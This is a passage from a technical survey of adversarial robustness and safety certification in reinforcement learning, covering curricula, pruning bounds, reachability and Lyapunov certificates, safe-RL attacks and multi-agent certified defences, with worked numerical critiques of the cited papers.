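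The clean returns stay high partly because of how the curriculum selects agents. Clean return makes up half of the score in step 3, so a copy that loses much of it usually drops out. Wu and Vorobeychik found that agents with a high clean return were more stable in later phases, which is a good reason for this rule. When they trained only one copy per phase on perturbed frames, the agents at the end of the curriculum did extremely badly, and the paper reports the best agent found along the way instead.

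This selection takes a lot of computation. Without skipping, Pong needed 22 budgets with three copies each, or 66 training runs of about 12 hours, which is 33 days on one graphics card. Even with skipping, repeated runs of the curriculum on RoadRunner ended with clean returns of 53,225, 44,275 and 41,620, so a difference of a thousand points between two methods means very little. To measure fairly how much clean return is lost to robust training, one would give the ordinary DQN as many attempts and keep its best agent too.

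Returns measured under attack can also be misleading. One agent trained with the RADIAL loss scored a perfect 21 on Pong under 30-step PGD at 20/255. When the attacker tried 1,000 random starting points with one gradient step each, the score fell to −20.9. Wu and Vorobeychik found that such networks have gradients close to zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no useful direction to follow. They therefore report the lowest return over all four attacks, but they used no trained attackers and computed no certificates.

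### Gains on new levels

Wu and Vorobeychik also ran the curriculum with PPO on two ProcGen games. On FruitBot, ordinary PPO scored 30.2 on its training levels and 26.1 on new ones. All six curriculum agents scored higher, with 30.9 to 32.1 on the training levels and 26.6 to 28.9 on the new ones. Nine agents that trained at a single budget from the start ranged from 24.7 to 31.5 on the training levels, so the difference between runs can exceed the gain. Each phase also added 25 million training steps, and the paper includes no ordinary agent trained for the same extra time, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the perturbations.

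On Jumper, the curriculum agents that started from ordinary PPO had clean returns between 8.7 and 9.1 on the training levels, and between 6.0 and 7.8 under attack at 40/255. Agents that trained at 40/255 from the start scored between 6.7 and 7.6 without an attack and at most 4.0 with one. Increasing the budget gradually gave higher returns with and without an attack, so training at the full budget immediately caused an avoidable loss. However, the curriculum agents trained for four phases instead of one, which may explain part of the difference.

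A robust agent can also score as well as a standard one without attacks because the game hardly requires looking at the screen. Wu and Vorobeychik left out a third ProcGen game, CoinRun, because always taking one fixed action scored about as well as RADIAL-PPO at any budget. Something similar may be happening on Freeway, where very different agents all scored around 20 under attacks of 20/255, a score an agent might get by mostly walking forward whatever it sees. Results from these games are weak evidence about tasks in which the right action depends on fine detail.

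### Pruning: the bound

Certified training often makes a network less sensitive at the expense of flexibility. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* looks for a cheaper way to do this by setting some of the network's weights to zero. Its guarantee combines the return-gap bound of Zhang and colleagues with the Lipschitz constant of the policy network:

largest loss under attack ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε.

Here α is the constant from the return-gap bound and L̃ is the layer-by-layer limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, which pruning can only lower. The factor c converts a shift in the network's output into total variation distance. For a Gaussian policy whose joint forces have standard deviation σ, c is 1/(σ√(2π)).

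The paper's experiments use σ = 0.1, which makes c about 4. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is then about 80,000 · L̃ · ε, while no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. On Hopper, where ε = 0.075, the bound is therefore informative only if L̃ is below about 0.03, which would mean the robot hardly reacts to its sensors. The proof also limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to ε, whereas the experiments allow an error of ε in each of Hopper's 11 readings, so the perturbation can be 3.3 times as long.

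The limit L̃ is itself loose. A layer of 256 × 256 weights, each 1/16 or −1/16, can be arranged to leave the length of every vector unchanged. Its true norm is then 1, but both of the paper's formulas for L̃ give 16.

For policies with discrete actions, the paper sets c to 1/4, which is slightly too small. If the scores of two actions change from 0 and 0 to 0.1 and −0.1, the total variation distance is 0.050, but the formula gives a bound of only 0.035. Replacing 1/4 with √2/4 fixes this, and pruning still cannot make the bound worse.

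### Pruning: the three-way split

The paper also divides the total shortfall of a pruned, attacked agent into three parts. Suppose a reference policy earns 100. The unpruned agent earns 90, the pruned one earns 85, and the pruned one earns 55 under attack. The shortfall of 45 then consists of

- 10 that the unpruned agent already lacked,
- 5 of clean return lost through pruning,
- 30 lost to the attack.

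If the unpruned agent earned 50 under attack, pruning lowered its clean return by 5 points and raised its return under attack by 5. The theorem replaces the last two parts with upper bounds. The bound on the clean loss grows with the size of the removed weights and with how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the weights, which favors removing the smallest weights first and in small steps. But both bounds contain the same huge constant α, so the theorem can't be used to predict how much pruning is best.

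The experiments use PPO agents trained with the SA penalty on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah for 50 million steps and pruned gradually after the first quarter of training. The aim is to find the *sweet spot*, the share of removed weights at which the average of clean and attacked return, each relative to the unpruned agent, is highest. The table shows the results for removing the smallest weights, averaged over five training runs.

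| Robot | Weights removed at the sweet spot | Clean return | Attacked return, average over attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |

Choosing the best pruning level after seeing the results inflates the measured gains from pruning. At that level, the attacked return rose by about a quarter with no loss of clean return, and on Walker2d the clean return rose by a third. Even if pruning had no effect, the best of several noisy results would probably beat the unpruned agent.

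The sweet spots are also less consistent than the paper suggests. Its main text places them at 30–50% for Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% for HalfCheetah. The appendix lists twelve, one for each robot and pruning method, and only four fall within those ranges. The text also describes robustness on Walker2d as collapsing beyond 50%, but the best Walker2d result in the table above is at 70%.

The appendix also lists the worst of the five training runs relative to the unpruned baseline. Only three of the twelve combinations beat the baseline, and removing the smallest weights on Walker2d reached just 53% of it. The paper presents these figures as confirmation that lucky runs don't explain the gains, but they hardly support that claim. The comparison may be too harsh, though, because the paper does not state whether the baseline is also a worst run.

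The paper claims up to 25% higher "certified robustness", but its experiments measure returns, not certificates, under four attacks. The gains were largest under the maximal action difference (MAD) and robust Sarsa (RS) attacks, and less consistent under an attack that steers the agent towards observations its value network scores low. All the policies were small networks that read joint positions and speeds, so the results may not hold for policies that read images.

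### Paying for caution only when it is needed

A policy trained for the worst case stays cautious even when the attacker is weak or absent. Suppose four driving policies earn the following returns. A policy's *regret* is how far its return falls below the best of the four under the same conditions.

| Policy | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 40 | −50 | 100 |
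| Balanced | 95 | 85 | 40 | 10 |
| Cautious | 60 | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| Timid | 55 | 50 | 45 | 45 |

Worst-case training selects the cautious policy because its return of 50 is the highest under the strong attack. Regret-based training minimises the largest regret and selects the balanced policy, which returns 10 less than the cautious policy under the strong attack but 35 more when nobody attacks. However, calculating regret requires an estimate of the best possible return under each attack, and an error in that estimate can make a policy look better or worse than it is.

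*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) keeps several policies instead of one. A policy is *dominated* if another does at least as well against every attacker and better against at least one. The timid policy is dominated by the cautious one, so the agent can discard it. The other three are each best under some conditions. During training, the method repeatedly searches for new non-dominated policies and adds them to a finite set. The agent can then choose a policy from this set to suit the attacker it faces.

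The agent may lack the information it needs to choose well. If it sees its return after each run, it can try the policies in turn and use the most successful one more often. Under the strong attack, one run of the ordinary policy would return 100 less than a run of the cautious one, which is tolerable in a game but not in a car. An attacker could also wait until the agent settles on the ordinary policy and then strike. Limiting the set to policies with an acceptable worst case would reduce the damage, but each policy would need a guarantee.

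CARRL applies the same idea more simply, because the operator can change its budget at run time. With a budget of 0, it acts like the ordinary DQN. In contrast, the self-adjusting penalty of Andam and colleagues adapts only during training and still produces one fixed policy.

Filtering observations before they reach the policy also leaves the trained policy unchanged. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, clean each observation in three ways and average the results. One filter adds random noise, another reconstructs the observation with a small network, and the third keeps only the main patterns found in ordinary driving data. In a motorway simulator, an attack cut an undefended DQN's return from 30.6 to 5.9, and the filters raised it to 18.4. The attack did not take the filters into account, so an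 attacker who knew about them might do more damage.

The paper does not report the return with the filters on and no attack, which is needed to judge how much the defence reduces performance. The reduction can be large, as it was when Sun and colleagues added noise to a RADIAL agent after training.

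## From guarantees for one step to safety over a whole run

An attacker may be able to crash a car even if most of its policy's actions are certified. Most certificates cover one action at one observation, while a crash usually results from many actions in a row.

### When some steps have no certificate

If every step of a run is certified, the attacked run is identical to the clean run, because each unchanged action leads the car to the next certified state. If the environment involves chance, this holds only for that run's sequence of chance events, because a different sequence can take the car to states that need their own certificates.

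After a single uncertified step, the certificates for later steps may no longer apply. If the attacker makes the car swerve at step 40, the car enters states that the clean run never visited, and the later certificates don't cover them. With m possible actions at each of n uncertified steps, there are up to mⁿ different runs. Zhang and colleagues swap the base and exponent and write nᵐ. For two actions and 20 steps, that gives 400 instead of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

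Even a high certification rate leaves many possible runs. SA-DQN certifies 98.4% of steps on BankHeist, which leaves 16 uncertified steps in every 1,000. If two actions are possible at each, there are 65,536 possible runs. A rate measured on clean runs also does not show how many steps the agent could certify after its first wrong action.

The proof also covers only the run's starting state. Zhang and colleagues measured certification rates over 50 runs per game. Even if all 50 runs have a certificate at every step, an attack might succeed from another start. In that case, probably fewer than 6% of starts lead to a run with an uncertified step, because at 6%, 50 random starts would all avoid such runs only about 4.5% of the time. This estimate applies only to starts drawn in the same way.

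The greedy worst-case reward is computed along only one of the possible runs, so it can miss the worst one. CROP's tree search covers all of them but is practical only for short runs. The smoothing certificates of Kumar and colleagues and the risk-averse certificates of Li and colleagues bound the outcome of a run without certifying each action.

### The same certificate with three outcomes

With continuous actions, an attacker can shift almost every force a little, so there is no list of branches to follow. The rest of the run depends on how the system responds to these shifts.

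Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step

next x = a·x + u, with u = −0.3 · (observed x).

The number a describes how the car moves without steering. At a = 1 it keeps its distance from the centre, and above 1 it slides outwards, as on a sloping road. If the sensor is off by at most ε, the steering is off by at most 0.3ε, whatever a is. The certificate for a single step is therefore the same on every road. Over a run, the sensor error e enters like this:

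next x = (a − 0.3)·x − 0.3·e.

Suppose the car starts at the centre and the attacker uses the full error in the same direction at every step.

| a | Share of x left after each step | Distance after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.30ε, 0.51ε, 0.66ε | ε |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.30ε, 0.57ε, 0.81ε | 3ε |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.30ε, 0.60ε, 0.90ε | 30ε |

With a sensor error of 10 cm, the car stays within 10 cm of the centre on the first road and within 30 cm on the second, however long it drives. On the third it is 3 metres off after 100 steps and still drifting. Testing with random noise would make the third road look much safer, because if the error switches at random between +10 cm and −10 cm, the typical distance after 100 steps is about 30 cm.

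A policy with a tighter certificate can do worse over a whole run. Reducing the steering factor from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the largest steering error to 0.2ε, but at a = 1.2 the car can then drift by 20ε in 100 steps, whereas it stayed within 3ε before. Raising the factor to 0.4 loosens the certificate to 0.4ε but keeps the car within 2ε. The penalties in SA-DDPG and SA-PPO favour weaker steering, and only the reward term counteracts this. A proof about the whole run therefore has to include the dynamics.

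### A certified budget for avoiding collisions

In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) account for the dynamics by simulating them. They argue that attacks are rare, so an agent should earn a high reward in ordinary conditions and only has to stay safe under attack. They therefore define a set of unsafe states separately from the reward. The certified budget ε* is the largest perturbation budget at which no sequence of perturbations can bring the agent into an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

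Safety depends on quantities such as the distance between two cars, so a safety rule is hard to state in terms of raw pixels. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik therefore split the policy into two networks. A perception network predicts the positions of the other vehicles from the image, and a DQN chooses an action from these predictions. During training, a simulator provides the true positions for the perception network to learn from. After training, the agent gets only the image.

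Their algorithm, TASC (tree-based adversarial safety certification), computes a lower bound on ε*. It first checks that the run without an attack is safe. Then, for each ε on a preset list, it

1. bounds the positions that the perception network could predict from any image within ε of the true one,
2. bounds the Q-values over these predictions and lists every action that might have the highest,
3. simulates each listed action and repeats the first two steps at the new state,
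4. moves on to the next ε if no branch reaches an unsafe state, and otherwise returns the last ε that passed.

When ε increases, the algorithm keeps the existing tree and adds only the newly possible actions. The program can stop at any time and return the budget verified so far. Because the lists contain every action the attacker can trigger, the returned budget is never too high. It can be too low, partly because the algorithm uses a single error size for all predicted positions. If a perturbation can shift the predicted position of a nearby car by 0.1 metres and that of a distant car by 2 metres, the algorithm computes the Q-value bounds as if both could shift by 2 metres.

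Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik also use the true positions in certified training. The loss for the perception network is

(lower bound − true value)² + (upper bound − true value)².

If another car is 21 metres away and the bounds on the prediction are 18 and 23, the loss is 3² + 2² = 13. It reaches 0 only if both bounds equal the true distance, so training with it encourages accurate predictions and tight bounds. The hybrid method first applies the RADIAL loss to the two networks as if they were one, then updates the perception network again with the loss on the distance bounds.

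They tested the methods in a motorway simulator on a three-lane road, on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic and at an exit. A state was unsafe if the car collided or came within one unit of distance of another vehicle. Neither ordinary training nor training on attacked images gave a useful certified budget. The hybrid method did well on both ordinary reward and certified budget in all three scenarios. The RADIAL loss and a version that trained the two networks separately on bounds were each best in some cases and poor in others.

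The tree search visited fewer than one in 10,000 nodes of the complete tree at a horizon of 10 steps. This fraction is weak evidence for the method because the program stops at 500 nodes. If the car has five actions, the complete tree has about 12 million nodes, so any search within the limit would visit fewer than one in 20,000. The search rarely reached the limit, which is better evidence for the method.

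The longest horizon was 15 steps, and the proof assumes that the world is deterministic and that a simulator reproduces it exactly. In the motorway scenario the other vehicles drove at constant speed, so the search tree has no branch where one of them brakes. The search also starts from a known true state. A car already under attack has only its perturbed reading and would need a proof for every state consistent with that reading.

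### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis handles continuous actions by computing, for every step, a set that contains all the states the system could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the run is safe for every attack within the budget. On the road with a = 1.2, the set after three steps is the interval from −0.81ε to 0.81ε.

The computed sets can grow far too quickly if the program treats the state and the action as unrelated. If the car is within c of the centre, the steering lies between −0.3(c + ε) and 0.3(c + ε). Adding the extremes gives a new limit of 1.5c + 0.3ε, which includes the impossible case of a car far to the right steering hard to the right. After ten steps, this calculation gives a limit of 34ε, but the true limit is 1.95ε.

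*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes to reduce this problem. A zonotope is a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. The state and the action can share multipliers, so if c is a shared multiplier, the program can subtract 0.3c from 1.2c and obtain 0.9c.

They also train DDPG agents on these sets. For each stored state, the program passes the whole perturbation box through the policy network and obtains a zonotope of possible actions. The update raises the estimated value of the action at the centre and reduces the logarithm of the zonotope's width. Because of the logarithm, halving the width lowers the loss by the same amount whether the width starts at 0.4 or 0.04. Another version also passes the action set through the Q-network and penalises the spread of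 Q-values.

After training, a reachability program computes a guaranteed lower bound on the return. In these tasks, the reward is minus the distance from a target. If the target altitude is 1 metre and a drone could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.2 metres at some step, the bound counts −0.2 for that step. The bound adds up these worst-case rewards, which may come from different runs, so it may be lower than any return the drone could get, but it is still valid.

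Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and two simplified drones, and verified the set-trained agents at budgets up to nine times larger than the other agents' budgets. Agents trained on attacked observations did well against their own attacks but had no better guaranteed returns than ordinary agents. Training on sets also made verification faster. On the navigation task it took 2 seconds, compared with 423 for the ordinary agent, and two of the four verification programs could not verify the ordinary agent. However, the comparison leaves out RADIAL-RL and the relaxation version of SA-DDPG, which also train on upper bounds, so part of the advantage may come from using bounds of any kind.

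The agents with the tightest action sets did worse at small budgets, and one drone reached its goal more slowly. Existing verification programs also cannot handle the MuJoCo robots, so on Hopper, Wendl and colleagues could only measure returns under attack.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) adds a simplified verification step to every training iteration. The resulting policies for a unicycle and a drone with six state variables were quick to verify, so they could be checked again while the system is running if the safety rules change. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) computes in advance which states around a planned route can still reach the goal safely, and trains a policy to stay among them. The method covers outside disturbances, and its final guarantee is statistical.

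Policies that take camera images as input are much harder to bound. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) compares the computed width of the action set with the largest change that an attack found inside the same set. The median ratio was 16 after set-based training and over 500 for the three comparison methods. Weak attacks may account for part of these ratios. If the bound is 16 times too wide, the guarantee for the car on the road with a = 1.0 would be 16ε when the true limit is ε.

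### Working backwards from a crash

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) starts from the unsafe states and works backwards in time. It defines V(x, t) as the smallest distance to failure that sensor errors can cause on a run that starts in state x at time t. At the end of the run, V is the current distance to failure. At every earlier moment, V is the smaller of the current distance and the lowest V that the errors can force at the next moment. Starting states where V is 0 or less are unsafe.

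Because the policy is fixed, the program can treat it as part of the system, so the only unknowns are the errors and outside disturbances. For a neural network policy, the program bounds the action separately at each point on a grid of states and assumes that the attacker can cause any action within those bounds. This assumption is cautious, but computing separate bounds avoids pairing states with actions that never occur together.

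In one test, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second for 20 seconds and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and proved the aircraft safe under one steering rule for error limits that covered 99.68% of them. With limits covering 99.7%, that rule was unsafe, but rules with other steering strengths still passed. One failing rule steered too strongly in response to the estimated position and overcorrected. Another gave so much weight to the estimated heading that the aircraft drifted off the runway.

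The 99.68% applies to the error on a single image, so it is not the probability of a safe run. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, all 200 errors would stay within the limits in only about 53% of runs. An error outside the limits does not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies.

In another test, a rover navigates in the dark, and its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second until it turns on its headlights. The method computed how long the rover could safely drive without them. Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each start, but these missed many of the starts that the proof identified as unsafe. On a simpler rover task, the verification program NNV, which follows sets of states, marked as unsafe a region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the method did.

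The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per coordinate, three coordinates need a million points, and the 17 coordinates of Walker2d, a walking robot, would need 10³⁴. The aircraft, the rover and a slowly drifting car are small enough to fit on such a grid.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, such as the distance from the goal, that must fall at every step. On the road with a = 1.2, the distance from the centre works:

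|next x| ≤ 0.9·|x| + 0.3ε.

The right-hand side is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 3ε, so the car always moves back towards a band of 3ε around the centre and cannot leave it once inside. The check involves only one step, but its conclusion holds for runs of any length from any start. At a = 1.3 the right-hand side is |x| + 0.3ε, which is never smaller than |x|, so the check correctly fails.

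The 0.3ε in this formula is the ordinary certificate on the action. A bound on the change in action can therefore be one part of a proof about the whole run, and the rest depends on the dynamics. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains a policy and a Lyapunov function for systems with bounded disturbances, assuming that the policy sees the true state. An observation error that shifts the action by a bounded amount affects the system much like such a disturbance, so this kind of method might be adapted to perturbed observations.

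*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) deals directly with policies that never see the full state. It trains a policy, a Lyapunov function and an observer, a network that estimates the state from sensor readings. It describes its certificates as the first for neural policies of this kind. They cover a pendulum whose angle is the only reading and a drone in two dimensions that measures distances along six laser beams. With an earlier formulation, the attack used in training always found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

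*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) handles the estimation error (the estimate minus the true state) in such a proof by adding it to the state variables. The Lyapunov function must then decrease for the combined state. This doubles the number of variables and adds another network to bound. These certificates do not automatically cover attacks, because the estimation error follows from the observer's calculations, whereas an attacker can choose a new sensor error at every step.

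*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies a Lyapunov function to the estimation error, which has to shrink despite an unknown disturbance. The proof requires solving a matrix inequality, which the paper calls extremely challenging for large networks.

### Attacks that raise the reward and break the rules

A guarantee on the return can miss a safety failure. Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 per metre and must not exceed a speed limit of 30 m/s. If an attacker makes the speedometer read 3 m/s too low, the car drives at 33 m/s and gets 10% more reward per second while breaking the limit.

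In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) study agents that maximise reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. They call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the limit. Every tempting policy must break the limit, because no policy that respects it can earn more than the best one. An attacker who raises the agent's reward above that level therefore makes the agent unsafe.

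The best permitted policy also tends to have an average cost at the limit. Suppose the limit is 10, a safe policy has a reward of 100 and a cost of 6, and a tempting one has a reward of 150 and a cost of 26. An agent that follows the tempting policy in 20% of runs and the safe one in the rest has an average cost of exactly 10 and a reward of 110. Any attack that raises this agent's average cost breaks the limit.

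Liu and colleagues built two attacks, maximum-reward and maximum-cost. Each uses a learned Q-function, for reward or cost respectively, to find the observation in the box that leads to the action with the highest Q-value. They tested both attacks on a simulated car, a drone and the four-legged Ant. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for speed and incurs costs for crossing a boundary or going too fast. In the Circle task, it earns reward for running in a large circle and incurs costs for leaving a smaller safe area. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the cost. The attack in the table is the maximum-reward one, and the last two columns show agents trained on observations it perturbed.

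| Task (budget) | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | SA penalty, attacked | Trained under attack, no attack | Trained under attack, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run (0.05) | 561 / 0 | 625 / 184 | 567 / 12 | 498 / 0 | 552 / 0 |
| Drone-Run (0.025) | 346 / 0 | 359 / 79 | 264 / 43 | 226 / 0 | 242 / 7 |
| Ant-Run (0.025) | 703 / 1 | 714 / 121 | 724 / 123 | 596 / 0 | 679 / 2 |
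| Car-Circle (0.05) | 447 / 1 | 296 / 89 | 469 / 94 | 275 / 0 | 281 / 2 |
| Drone-Circle (0.025) | 707 / 5 | 122 / 20 | 84 / 20 | 358 / 0 | 364 / 2 |
| Ant-Circle (0.025) | 187 / 4 | 232 / 81 | 247 / 82 | 123 / 0 | 129 / 3 |

In four of the six tasks, the attack raised both the ordinary agent's reward and its cost, so a test that measured only reward would not have detected the attack. On Ant-Run, the attack raised the SA agent's reward from 700 to 724 and its cost from below 1 to 123. The MAD attack lowered the reward but did little to raise the cost, perhaps because a robot that moves badly stays away from the boundaries.

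Training under attack kept costs low but reduced the reward earned without an attack by 11% to 49%. The agents also faced the same kind of attack in testing as in training. These attacks use Q-values that assume no later perturbations, so a learned attacker might do more damage.

The paper's theory gives little protection. It bounds the cost under attack in terms of how quickly the policy changes with the observation. If the largest cost per step is 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. But if a perturbation can change the action probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.05, the bound is more than 20,000. The bound becomes useful only when the distance is below about 0.0025.

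A low cost can also be misleading. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) points out that the cost of a run is the rate of violations multiplied by the length of the run. A robot that breaks a rule on 2% of 1,000 steps has a cost of 20. If an attack makes it break the rule on 10% of steps and fall over after 100, the cost drops to 10. The paper therefore also reports violations per step and how often runs end early. Something similar may explain the ordinary drone's low cost on Drone-Circle, where the attack cut its reward from 707 to 122.

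*TCRL* (2026) trains agents to stay safe under perturbations that are linked from one step to the next, like the constant error that made the car drift. A network estimates the worst-case cost, so training needs no explicit attacker. As with WocaR-RL's critic, an error in that network can make the estimate too low.

Policy smoothing could certify safety directly if the agent received a reward of 1 for a run without violations and 0 otherwise. If 99% of noisy runs have no violation and the total attack budget equals the noise level σ, the formula of Kumar and colleagues guarantees that at least Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 91%, of noisy runs stay free of violations under any attack within that budget. For a budget of 2σ, the guarantee falls to about 63%.

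## Several agents, and learning from a fixed dataset

A warehouse may run ten robots in the same aisles, each choosing its moves from its own sensor readings. The certificates in the earlier sections each cover one agent. Even if every robot has one, the guarantee for the whole team is much weaker than the guarantee for each robot.

### How certificates weaken in a team

Suppose each of ten robots has a certificate on 99% of its steps. If the steps without certificates occur independently, all ten robots are certified at once on about 90% of steps (0.99¹⁰). Over 100 steps, a single robot has a certificate for every action in 37% of runs, but the whole team does in fewer than one run in 20,000. If each robot has two possible actions at a step, the team has 1,024 possible joint actions.

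A wrong action by one robot also changes what the other robots correctly observe. If a false reading makes one robot turn into another's path, the second robot and those behind it have to stop. The second robot's certificate doesn't help because it only covers sensor errors around that robot's state before its neighbour turned.

### A game with one attacker per agent

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends the SA-MDP to teams. In its *state-adversarial Markov game*, each agent has its own adversary, which sees the true state and reports a false one from a permitted set. Two agents in the same state may therefore receive different reports. All agents share one reward, which the adversaries try to minimise.

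For any fixed set of agent policies, a worst set of adversaries exists, by the same argument as for one agent. A team policy that is best from every starting state may not exist, and the three-state ring is a counterexample with a team of one. Han and colleagues also prove that there may be no Nash equilibrium that covers every state at once. Each state has a one-step equilibrium between the agents and adversaries, but the equilibria at two states can require different behaviour from agents that cannot tell the states apart.

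Their solution is the *robust agent policy*, which maximises the worst-case return averaged over the starting states. It always exists if the states and actions are finite, but it depends on where runs start. In the ring, if all three starting states are equally likely, the best policy is to stay whatever the agent observes, which earns 66.7 on average. If every run starts in state 1, that policy earns 0, while the best policy without memory earns about 61.

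The training method, RMA3C, gives each agent a policy network, an adversary network and a critic that sees the true state during training. The policies and the adversaries learn at the same time, by gradient steps in opposite directions. In one task, three agents must spread out to cover three landmarks. RMA3C's team had a return of −401 under trained adversaries, and three other methods had returns between −516 and −572. Every team trained against the same adversaries it faced in the test, so the results are weak evidence of how the teams would do against new attackers, and RMA3C produces no certificate.

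### Certifying a team by smoothing

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) describe their method in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as the first to provide certificates for cooperative teams. Each agent picks its action by a vote over noisy copies of its observation, as S-DQN does.

Mu and colleagues certify each agent separately and take the smallest radius as the team's, because a single vote on the whole team's joint action gives small radii. Suppose each of four agents prefers one of two actions on 90% of the noisy copies, independently. In a joint vote, the preferred joint action gets only 66% of the votes, and the certified radius is 0.93σ for the errors of all four agents combined, or 0.46σ per agent if the errors are spread evenly. With separate votes, each agent has a radius of 1.28σ.

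As with CROP, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 1% per agent, a step with ten agents has up to a 10% chance of containing a wrong certificate. A run of 200 such steps involves 2,000 tests and may contain 20 wrong certificates. The strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Mu and colleagues prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of issued certificates that are wrong.

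Suppose four agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2. An agent's p-value is the chance of seeing a majority at least as large as its own if its preferred action really won fewer than half the votes. At an error level of 0.05, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.0125 and certifies one agent. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the sorted p-values with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and certifies three.

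Mu and colleagues also multiply each p-value by the agent's *importance*, which is the team's Q-value for the chosen actions minus the average Q-value when this agent's action varies as it does under noise. They aim to ignore agents whose actions hardly matter, but the printed algorithm seems to do the opposite. Suppose an agent has a p-value of 0.005 and takes a different action on about half the copies, which lowers the team's Q-value by 10. Its importance is about 5, so its p-value becomes 0.025. The agent then fails at the 0.01 level, and the algorithm leaves it out when taking the smallest radius. Another agent, whose alternative action lowers the Q-value by only 0.05, passes with a p-value of 0.1. Multiplying all rewards by ten would also change which agents pass, so the adjusted values no longer control the error rate.

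This adjustment is hardly needed, because the strict correction reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 10,000 copies and a 90% majority, one test at the 1% level certifies a radius of 1.24σ. Correcting for all 2,000 tests reduces it to 1.21σ.

### A lower bound on the team's reward

Mu and colleagues bound the reward of a whole run by searching a tree of possible runs for the lowest total reward, as CROP does for one agent. If an agent fails the test at some state, the search follows its two most popular actions.

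The search as printed can miss an attack that makes an agent take its third-choice action. It sets the radius so that the top two actions together keep more than half the votes, but a third action can still win. If three actions have 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, this rule gives a radius of 0.67σ. An attack of length 0.5σ could raise the third action's share to 43% and leave about 28% for each of the others.

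The tests used two small games, with 10,000 noisy copies per decision. VDN and QMIX are training methods that learn a value for each agent. VDN adds these values, while QMIX combines them with a network.

| Game and team | Radius, σ = 0.03 | Certified reward / reward under PGD | Radius, σ = 0.1 | Certified reward / reward under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, 2 agents, VDN | 0.0117 | 79.84 / 79.84 | 0.0309 | 79.84 / 79.84 |
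| Checkers, 2 agents, QMIX | 0.0144 | 19.96 / 19.96 | 0.0384 | 19.96 / 19.96 |
| Switch, 4 agents, VDN | 0.0147 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 0.036 | 14 / 14.4 |
| Switch, 4 agents, QMIX | 0.0173 | −20 / −20 | 0.038 | −20 / −20 |

The certified reward almost always equals the reward under attack, so the bound is tight in these games. But the search determines the radius, so an operator cannot choose an attack size and get the guaranteed reward for it. The paper lists a radius of 0.284 for VDN on Switch at σ = 0.06. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.2 at that noise level, so the figure is probably a misprint for 0.0284.

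### Messages from compromised teammates

Robots in a team often send each other what they see. An attacker who hacks one robot can make it send anything, so a small perturbation budget doesn't describe this threat. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the number of false messages. In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages, and the attacker can rewrite up to C of them at every step, where C < (N − 1)/2.

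In AME (ablated message ensemble), an agent learns to act on its own observations and a random subset of k messages. When deployed, it computes an action for every possible subset of k messages, then takes the most common action if actions are discrete, or the median of each coordinate if they are continuous. With ten agents and k = 2, this takes 36 passes through one network.

If two of the nine messages are false, 21 of the 36 pairs contain only honest messages, and 15 contain at least one false one. An action with 16 or more votes must therefore have the support of at least one honest pair. In general, the winning action must have more votes than

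(number of subsets of N − 1 messages) − (number of subsets of N − 1 − C messages),

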